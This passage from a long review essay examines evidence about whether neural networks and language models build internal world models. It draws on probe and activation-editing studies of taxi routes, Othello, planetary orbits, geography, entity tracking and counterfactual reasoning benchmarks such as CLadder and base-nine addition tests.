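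To test whether the network used these codes, the researchers removed the code for the taxi's actual corner and added the code for another corner, one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that led from the new corner to the destination. It chose that turn 8% of the time when they used codes for random corners, and never without the edit.

The network also encodes where streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's code, gave the network a turn, and measured which intersection's code grew most. For 77% of streets, the code for the correct next intersection did. So the network not only records the taxi's state but also has an approximate transition function, which maps a position and a turn to the next position. This is more than the Othello probes and edits showed.

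The network's routes implied an impossible map because its codes for thousands of intersections overlap, sharing a small part of the space of possible activations. On long rides that are still far from their destination, the code for the true location weakens, and the code for another intersection can take over. Such rides are very rare in training. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection. Many of these turns are also legal at the true location, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes.

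This explanation also applies to the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same corner, 94 of which failed the test, and could read the correct corner from the network after both routes in every pair. The failures came later, as the continuations led into unfamiliar territory. When the researchers kept strengthening the code for the correct location, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Many compression failures remained, so weak location codes can't explain every failure.

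They found no comparable map in the network trained on shortest routes. Only 13% of intersections had codes that identified them at least 90% of the time. The original study's probe had located the taxi in 91% of cases, perhaps because many rides pass through the same busy corners. The original study concluded that the networks are very far from recovering the street map. That seems right for this network but too harsh for the one trained on random walks, which has a world model in the internal sense but doesn't use it reliably on unfamiliar routes.

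*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in language models fine-tuned on random sequences of moves in a block-stacking puzzle. On puzzles with more blocks than in training, the models reached none of the goals, and their output probabilities separated valid moves from invalid ones less well. Linear probes on the models' activations could still distinguish the two.

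### What a network assumes when it learns a new task

A network could use a map for the task it trained on but not when learning another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an "inductive bias probe". Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a system that extrapolates from them has to favour some rules over others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. Someone who thinks of a taxi route as a position on a map would expect two routes that end at the same corner to have the same answer to a new question about location.

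In their simplest example, a marker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put. "Right" and "right, right, left" both leave it at position 2. The researchers first train a network to predict the next move. They then give each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, retrain the network on 100 labelled sequences, and look at its answers for other sequences. They do this for 100 random labellings. If *m*(*x*) is the retrained network's answer for sequence *x*, the two measures are

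respecting state = P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | same state )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | different states )

Two different positions often get the same label by chance, so the researchers rescale both measures so that a score of 0 is uninformative and a score of 1 is perfect. A network needs to do well on both, because one that gave every position the label 0 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any positions.

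The researchers compared several network designs, including the transformer, which most language models use, and the LSTM, an older recurrent design. They trained the "untrained" networks on the labelled examples without first training them to predict moves.

| Network | Line, respecting | Line, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
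| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the five-position line, every trained network predicted legal moves essentially 100% of the time, yet the transformer treated many sequences as different even though they ended at the same position. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not improve the transformer's first score and lowered its second.

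The Othello result doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. A network's activations may contain traces of the order of play as well as the board, and 100 arbitrary labels do little to favor one over the other. A low score is evidence about which information the network uses when it learns something new, rather than which information it represents.

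Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. When they retrained networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the right moves. The trained transformer distinguished boards less well when they had the same legal moves (0.46) than when they didn't (0.63). However, the taxi network grouped intersections in much the same way and still had a separate code for each one.

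It is also unclear how much the scores matter in practice. The researchers retrained the Othello networks on useful questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer that had learned to predict moves got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, so its earlier training had taught it something about the board. The paper reports that networks with better scores did better on these tasks, but it gives the correlations without their signs. Calculating from the published figures gives a correlation of about −0.96 between score and accuracy on a question about edge squares, which means that higher scores went with worse performance. This correlation is mainly due to one untrained network with an extreme score.

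### Planets without gravity

In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions.

The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

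The researchers then tested whether the network's inductive bias favoured Newton's law of gravitation,

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They retrained the network to output the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. At the other points, its force arrows were often wrong in length and direction. A simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same amount of data.

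For a larger test, they retrained the network on about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's answers. They did this for five separate samples of systems and got a different formula each time. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The predictor with access to the true state gave Newton's law all five times.

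Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the network's answers don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it has five different laws. The same retrained network gave all the answers, and a formula search will return a strange formula whenever its input is noisy.

The force test also depends on the planet's mass, which an orbit barely reveals. A light planet and a heavy one in the same orbit around a star move almost identically, so even a perfect Newtonian predictor couldn't infer the planet's mass from its positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by rescaling the forces within each orbit in the solar-system test and, in the larger test, by including two true values from each new orbit in the retraining data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar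 mass, whose masses visibly affect their motion. The implied force was still wrong, falling off exponentially with distance.

The paper also includes a small test of three general-purpose models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet around a sun and gave the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models had to predict the other forces. Within one orbit, the force is a constant divided by the squared distance, so a model that recognized the quantity would have needed only one known value. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could presumably have recited Newton's law, so the test suggests that they didn't apply it when the numbers were unlabelled. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three.

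### Two ways to predict an orbit

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Newton later derived the ellipses from his law of gravitation. A planet pulled by only one star follows an ellipse unless it escapes. An astronomer can therefore predict its path by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing around the curve, or by calculating the force at each moment and updating the planet's position in small steps. If nothing else pulls on the planet, both methods give the same positions.

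They differ once something changes. Suppose a planet is in a circular orbit at 1 AU, and either a collision makes it 10% faster or the star's mass suddenly doubles.

| Change | Distance from the star, by Newton's law | Distance from the star, by continuing the old ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 AU | 1 AU |
| Planet 10% faster | Between 1 and about 1.5 AU | 1 AU |
| Star's mass doubled | Between 1/3 and 1 AU | 1 AU |

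The force law works like the simulator in Andreas's comparison, and the old ellipse is closer to the orrery. Someone could fit a new ellipse after observing enough new positions, but they couldn't use the old one to predict the collision's effect beforehand. Both methods fit records of undisturbed orbits equally well, which is a simple case of the problem that the causal hierarchy theorem describes.

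### Ellipses from long memories, forces from short ones

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. A network starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in the learned lists that best matched the true coordinate, and the match had an *R*² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Represented by these lists, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds.

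They argue that a network can't calculate gravity if it can't recover distances. This is plausible but not conclusive, because they measured only the network's starting representation of each token, and a network that predicts positions so accurately may recover distances in its later layers. In smaller experiments with a single oscillating coordinate, more bins made the spatial map worse and more data made it better. Doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

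One solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network continued from its own predictions, often sending the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. When they added random noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to recover from such errors and outperformed the token-based networks at every amount of data they tried.

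It still didn't learn to calculate forces very accurately. What it learned depended on how many past positions it could use, as linear probes of its activations showed:

| Past positions available | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. If **r** is the planet's position and **a** is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, then over a short time step Δ*t*

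**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ + **a**ₜ Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the star. A network given only the two most recent positions must compute something close to that term to predict the next one accurately. With 100 positions, it can fit a curve to them instead.

This is good evidence that the original failure depended on the set-up. It doesn't show that the two-position network could predict orbits correctly if the star's mass changed, because every orbit in the simplified data had the same star. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so a network limited to them couldn't distinguish a heavy star from a light one. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't edit the activations to check whether the network used the forces they found.

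The network with the longer memory also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Developers choosing between the two networks by accuracy on ordinary orbits would have picked the one that fits ellipses. The researchers got a force law only because they already knew that Newton's law doesn't require a long history of positions. On this point, the reply supports Vafa and colleagues' warning that accurate prediction doesn't reveal which model a network has learned.

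### Newer tests with physical systems

Other work also finds that a network can capture one physical regularity and miss another. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) trained a model on simulated positions and velocities, without labelling any physical quantities. The model's internal frequencies followed Kepler's law that a planet's orbital frequency is proportional to *a*^(−3/2), where *a* is half the ellipse's longest diameter, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991. This law relates the size of an orbit to its timing, so the result is evidence of a Keplerian model but provides little information about forces.

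*Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) tested whether networks that simulate projectiles, pendulums and springs conserve energy. In trajectories from one kind of network, energy varied thousands of times more than in the true trajectories. Even small errors produce a large ratio because true energy barely varies, but the drift does show that fairly accurate short-term predictions don't guarantee conservation. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that video models trained only to predict pixels reproduce physical laws to varying degrees. It also cautions that a model that generates a wrong video may still have learned the law, much as the taxi network's wrong turns didn't prove that it lacked a map.

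In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to the force test with new orbit networks that still used 7,000 bins. They retrained each network on 25 true forces per orbit and measured how closely the directions of its predicted forces matched the true directions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no agreement on average. Gravity always points towards the star, so a network needs only the relative positions to get the direction right. The ordinary next-token network scored 0.34.

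Another network predicted positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own representation of each body would change from one step to the next. It scored 0.54. Both changes are general and don't build in the law of gravity, so the result fits the view that the set-up matters. But at 0.54 the arrows are still often far off, and the result comes from a single training run.

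Christou and colleagues then doubled the star's mass without retraining. The ordinary network's score fell to 0.27 and the other's to 0.41. The star was heavier from the start and the networks received the resulting positions, so they didn't have to predict how a heavier star would change an orbit. Doubling the mass also doesn't change the direction of the force at a given position. A more direct test would double the mass partway through an orbit, include the change in the network's input, and score its predictions before it receives any new positions.

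## Looking inside language models trained on ordinary text

Researchers can't list everything ordinary text describes, so when they look inside general language models, they pick something small they can check, such as the position of a city or the contents of a box.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 family of models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the network, saved the activations for the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. They did the same for the year of death of 37,539 historical figures. On names they had not been trained on, the probes for the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in coordinates and 84% of the variation in year of death. For places within New York City, many of them obscure,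 they accounted for only 36% of the variation in coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that a probe could produce a good world map even if the activations recorded only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn from its training examples where each country lies. They therefore trained probes with one country left out at a time. These probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the network has a map of its own.

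They also found a neuron in the smallest model whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When a prompt ended with a title, its creator and "was written in 19", fixing this neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted. This is some evidence that the model uses the neuron's information to predict dates, though they showed the effect for only three works. They described their findings as ingredients of a world model, but said that a map and a timeline are not a dynamic causal model.

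### What word counts already contain

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of this map is available without a language model. He repeated the analysis with static word vectors, lists of 300 numbers that summarize which other words a word tends to appear near. A word's vector is the same in every sentence, and no network processes the name. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name.

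| What the probe reads | Variation explained, latitude and longitude | Median error | Correlation with latitude within countries | Variation explained, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 48% and 55% | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 54% |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 79% and 79% | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 80% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 89% and 90% | 758 km | 0.36 | 82% |

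The vectors contain geography because people write about neighbouring places in similar words. For example, the names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and the names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American universities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that simple statistics of which words occur together lead word vectors to represent the seasons as a circle and geography as a curved sheet, and reports that its theory's predictions also hold in larger models.

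The percentages in the table also make the maps look more detailed than they are. Guessing the average position of places in each place's country would account for 96–97% of the variation. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

So a successful probe is poor evidence of a map. But Llama-2's typical error was less than a third of the error for the article vectors. And after Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that identified the country, a new probe could still put places within a country in roughly the right order. He doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world, and his argument doesn't cover experiments that edit activations. A representation derived from word statistics could still be a map if the network used it as one.

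Word statistics are a much less plausible explanation for facts that hold only in one text. For example, the general use of the word "peach" doesn't show that the peach in a particular text is now in Box 1.

### Beakers and boxes

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) looked for facts of this kind in two older models, BART and T5. One set of texts, called Alchemy, listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. After the models were trained further on such texts, linear probes correctly identified the final contents of about 75% of the beakers. This was only a modest improvement on assuming that nothing had changed (63%) or probing an untrained network (65%). The probes got every beaker right in only 8% of texts for BART and 14% for T5.

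Their activation edit is more convincing. They wrote two texts with the same starting contents, one ending with the first beaker being drained and the other with the second. They then replaced the first text's activations for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the second text. If the activations represent the beakers, the model should now treat both as empty, although only one was drained in each text. They had the model write the next instruction and checked whether it made sense with both beakers empty.

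| Activations used | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| First text | 20% | 38% |
| Second text | 16% | 29% |
| Combination of the two | 58% | 75% |

The researchers checked something that follows from the beaker being empty rather than just asking the model whether it was empty, much as the Othello edits checked which moves were legal. However, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models' predictions on Alchemy instead of using probes, and got contrary results. The models may have represented the beakers without using that information reliably.

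BART and T5 also have an advantage over most current language models because they read the whole input at once. Their activations for a beaker's first description can reflect a later instruction, which isn't possible in a model that reads from left to right.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, investigated how language models trained on ordinary text keep track of changing facts. Each text described seven boxes, then said that objects were added, removed or moved, and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". A model could update a record of every box's contents as it reads, or it could gather the relevant statements only when it reaches the incomplete sentence.

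The evidence favours the view that the model works out what is in a box only when the question about that box arrives. At the last token of CodeLlama-13B's input, linear probes correctly identified whether an object was in the box in question nearly 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. Probes for the location of each mentioned object, regardless of which box the question was about, were right less than 30% of the time. The researchers also found no sign that the model worked through the actions in order, either from one token to the next or from one layer to the next. A linear probe could miss a running list of the boxes' contents stored in a more complicated form, but the model's mistakes also fit the view that it doesn't keep one.

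The model makes these mistakes because it seems to mark an object as removed without recording which box it came from. In the original test each object was in only one box, so this shortcut always gave the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted that the shortcut would fail on new texts, such as one that puts a hat in Box 3 and then says to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should still be in Box 3.

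| New text | CodeLlama-13B wrongly leaves the object out | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly leaves the object out |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| Removes one of two identical objects | 56% | 27% |
| Removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

When the researchers erased the mark from the activations, the missing hat reappeared in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. This is unusually good evidence about a transition rule, because it shows which rule the models use instead of the correct one and where that rule will fail, and erasing the mark partly repairs the errors. But the rule is a heuristic, and the larger model's 1% error rate in the last row suggests that this model has a better method for some cases.

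Other networks do compute the effects of actions. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained or fine-tuned models to give the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. Some learned a procedure close to an "associative scan", which combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so eight swaps take three steps instead of eight. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. These models were trained specifically for this task. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models took a shortcut partly because the texts name every object, so the answer can be copied from the text.

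### Above, below and behind

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation from the model's activations almost perfectly. The researchers then projected the activations onto a few dimensions that captured the relations well. In this projection, opposites such as "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and adding the directions for "above" and "right" gave almost exactly the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". The average similarity for such sums was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, but it was only 0.40 in the full activations.

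To test whether the model used these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the edit every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind".

Tehenan and colleagues made this edit at the last token, just before the model answered, so it may only have made a particular word more likely. They also asked the model only for the direction. If the edit moved the cup in the model's representation of the scene, it should also change related answers, such as whether the table is above the cup or whether a ball dropped from the table would land on the cup. They say their work doesn't address movement.

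### Replacing Texas with California

Anthropic's circuit study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, edited a fact that the prompt never mentions. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time, completed it with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might simply have associated Dallas with Austin. The researchers distinguished these possibilities in four steps:

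1. They built a replacement model that approximately reproduces Claude's activations from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable idea. They used it to trace which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" likely. There was also a shortcut that didn't go through Texas.
2. They returned to Claude itself and suppressed groups of features. Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas, but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give an answer that wasn't a capital.
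3. They traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California.
4. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento".

The last step changed one represented fact, and the answer changed to match, even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". So for this prompt, Claude represents the state and uses that representation to produce its output, as the internal sense of "world model" requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a successful swap doesn't prove that the swapped activations are the only cause of an answer, and the shortcut in the first step is an example of another cause. It recommends combining swaps with suppression, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

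The experiment is weaker evidence about world models in general, because the model looks up one stored fact and uses it to look up another, without having to predict how anything in the world changes. The prompt also tests only one consequence of the edit, so we don't learn whether the edited model would name California's governor or its largest city. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

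The study also found some planning ahead. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the next line, which ends with that word. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated "green" instead, the probable last word changed, but only if they made the edit at the line break. They found such features in about half the poems they examined. These features represent something that hasn't happened yet, though it is the model's own next line and not an event in the world.

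### Changing a fact without changing what follows

A what-if question requires a model to keep the supposed facts separate from the actual ones. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how three small models do this with texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They trained an edit to a few directions in the activations until it switched the model's answer from one colour to the other. An edit trained on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals ("If things were different, the cup would be green"), also worked on paintings, beliefs and memories. In Qwen2.5-3B, it switched the answer in 81–85% of these new cases, compared with 28–38% for a random edit of the same size. The models therefore seem to have a fairly general way of marking which version of the world a fact belongs to.

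The next experiment tested whether a consequence changes when the fact it depends on changes. A text gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. Steele and colleagues trained one edit to change the colour the model reported and another to change the person it named. They then measured how often each edit changed each answer.

| Edit trained to change | Qwen2.5-3B, colour | Qwen2.5-3B, person | Falcon3-3B, colour | Falcon3-3B, person |
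|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| The person | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

After the first edit, Qwen could report that a blue cup was red and still give it to Anna. Steele and colleagues conclude that a model's activations represent the colour it reports separately from the colour it reasons with. If so, a test like Tehenan and colleagues', in which a model only names the edited fact, gives little evidence about whether the model would draw the right conclusions from that fact.

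The position of the edit may explain part of this. Steele and colleagues edited Qwen at layer 34 of 36, which leaves few later layers to apply a rule to the new colour. They edited Falcon3 at layer 13 of 22, where the person changed about half the time. Training the colour edit at earlier layers of Qwen would show whether the two colours are separate or the edit came too late.

### Does the network run through the process?

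Most of this evidence concerns states, such as where a city is or what a box contains. The experiments on beakers, Dallas and the sorting rule test whether something that depends on a state changes when the state does. Only the experiments on boxes and swaps directly test how actions change a state, and neither found a network that goes through the actions one at a time. None of these studies found a language model that represents the stages of a physical process, such as a glass sliding, falling and breaking, before it answers a what-if question.

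*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) comes closer to a direct test, with numbers instead of text. A network receives a series of pairs (*x*, *y*) that follow an unstated rule with some noise. It must then predict what *y* would have been in one of those pairs if *x* had been different. Like the question about the boat in the hidden current, this takes all three of Pearl's steps. According to Steele and colleagues, the network encodes the rule's hidden parameter, and its attention layers, which carry information between tokens, do most of the calculation. But researchers trained this network on such problems, and the calculation doesn't unfold over time.

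How well a model can reason without writing anything down also limits what it could simulate internally. The blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research reports tests in which models answered questions that combine two or three facts, like the Dallas question, with no written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions right. An older model, Claude Opus 4, got 31% and 7%. These tests included filler text, a count from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The count contains no information about the question, so the improvement presumably comes from extra computation in the activations. Gemini's scores are rough because users can't turn its reasoning off, and the tester had to work around that.

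### When the steps are on the page

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. With the boxes, a model could write after each action, "Box 1 now contains the peach and the watch." The state is then in the text, where anyone can read it. To write the next line, the network needs only the latest list and the next action. The network still contains the rule for applying the action, but it no longer has to represent a long series of changes at once.

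When a model writes out a result, that result re-enters the network at the first layer, which avoids the limit that kept Othello-GPT from updating its board move by move. Written steps also shorten the stretch of text over which the network must track a change. Tang and colleagues found that some of the information about changes to a box fades as more actions follow, and they suggest that this fading is why written reasoning helps.

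Whether such a system has an internal world model depends on where we draw its boundary. The written list is outside the network, as is a physics program that an agent might run. If we count the network and its text as one system, the list represents the state, but we still have to test whether the system uses it. This is easier than testing whether it uses something in its activations, because a researcher can change "peach" to "apple" in the list and see whether the answer changes.

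As Steele and colleagues note, earlier studies found that what a model writes does not always reflect the computation behind its answer. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026) compared a model's activations under two versions of a prompt while keeping the written response the same. When the researchers copied activations from one version to the other, the probabilities of the next words shifted towards those of the version the activations came from. Since the written response was identical in both cases, the difference must have come from information in the model's activations.

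## Questions with altered premises and changed rules

What-if questions test for a world model in the behavioural sense, but the answers may have been in a model's training data. To check for this, researchers change a premise or rule in a task so that the familiar answer becomes wrong but the reasoning required stays the same. They then compare the model's scores on the original and altered versions.

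### Addition in base nine

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks, including two-digit addition. In base ten, 27 + 62 = 89. Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. The right-hand digits, 7 and 2, add up to nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The left-hand digits and the carried 1 also add up to nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. A model that recited the familiar sum would answer 89, which contains a digit that base nine doesn't have.

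The table gives the share of 1,000 sums that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got right in each base.

| Base | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 60% |
| 9 | 23% | 39% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 11 | 38% | 57% |
| 16 | 63% | 74% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10, probably because bases 8 and 16 are common in computing. To check that GPT-4 had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues asked it which number follows a given one. It got 90% of these questions right in base 9, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its wrong sums. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score on base-9 addition rose to 88%.

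Other tasks showed similar drops. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about whether a four-move chess opening was legal, it was right 88% of the time with the normal starting position and 54% of the time with the knights and bishops swapped. The second result was close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though GPT-4 could always say where the pieces started. On logic problems, accuracy fell less, from 99% to 83%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

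Wu and colleagues concluded that models combine reasoning with recitation, because most scores under the changed rules were above chance and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do better under the changed ones too. They acknowledged that the altered tasks may simply be harder. For example, sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average, and people in a hurry would probably make more mistakes in base nine too.

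These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because a current model can write a much longer calculation or run a short program that adds in any base. Small models still had trouble with changed rules in 2025. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when problems included a rule that contradicted a known fact, accuracy fell from 75% to 41% for a seven-billion-parameter model and from 64% to 36% for a three-billion-parameter model. In their written reasoning, the models used the memorised fact instead of the new rule.

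Large models do much better, at least on short questions. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a 2023 set of factual questions that each suppose something false. All six got between 90% and 93% right.

### Causal questions with a calculated answer

The best-known formal test, CLadder, dates from 2023 and covers all three of Pearl's levels. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains that its makers used a program to calculate the answers to 10,000 questions from causal graphs, then put the questions into ordinary language. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, and a typical one gives a few probabilities and asks whether a treatment would make recovery more likely. Some versions use invented words or causal links that contradict common sense.

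In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. They gave the questions to language models and to a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many yes-or-no rules. The random forest used only superficial features of each question, such as its length, whether it contained certain words, and whether the first probability was larger than the second.

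| System | All questions | Effect of a treatment | Counterfactuals without chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 97% | 49% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71% | 99% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), no reasoning | 81% | 96% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), with reasoning | 95% | 99.6% | 94% |

The random forest does well because CLadder's questions follow patterns. For nearly all questions about a treatment's effect, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer, even when the question contains seven probabilities. In the earlier hospital example, the same rule would give the wrong answer. More questions like that would expose a model that relied on the rule.

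Clarke and colleagues think that the language models most likely learned such patterns from CLadder questions in their training data, since copies of the test are all over the internet. Four small models that initially scored between 52% and 64% all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 CLadder questions. When the researchers removed the description of the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when some or all of the probabilities were removed.

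This is good evidence that a high overall score on CLadder proves little, but weaker evidence that the models can't reason about causes. A sensible person told that 90% of treated patients recovered, but not how many untreated patients did, would guess that the treatment helped and would usually be right. The answers to some questions also don't depend on the numbers.

The last column of the table also counts against the explanation based on superficial patterns. The random forest was no better than chance at questions about what would have happened in a particular case, while GPT-5.5 got 94% of them right when it could reason first. GPT-5.5 might have learned subtler patterns than the random forest could detect, but recognising a familiar pattern shouldn't require much written reasoning, and without reasoning GPT-5.5 scored only 70%.

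GPT-5.5 also did equally well on CLadder's "easy" and "hard" questions (94%), although the hard ones systematically reverse the direction of the causal effects in the same stories. A model that had only learned the usual direction of the effects in each story would have failed one of the two sets.

Some models, however, are sensitive to small changes in a question. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", even though no causal model of the situation would depend on that word. It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time.

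### Two scores for the same model

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about invented events with names like "Ziklo". A simple question has the form "X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y. Would Y occur if X didn't?" GPT-4o got 53% right, when guessing would get 50%, and 76% when instructed to draw up the causal graph and reason through it. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories.

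Later results conflict. GPT-5.5 scored 84% in the tests by Wang and colleagues but about 50% in those by Clarke and colleagues, who asked for a one-word answer. The one-word limit can't easily explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.5 still scored 50% when it could reason before answering. Clarke and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar questions. But their random forest, trained on CLadder, got 79% of these questions right, so even GPT-5.5's 84% isn't much evidence of causal reasoning.

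The wording may be part of the problem. The question about X and Y has a definite answer only if each event has no other possible cause. In everyday English, "smoking causes cancer" doesn't imply that non-smokers never get it, so "Y might occur anyway" could be a reasonable answer.

### Counterfactuals that run as code

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many supposedly counterfactual tests leave out the step of inferring hidden factors from what happened. Their questions use short programs with a hidden number, so a computer can check every answer by rerunning the program.

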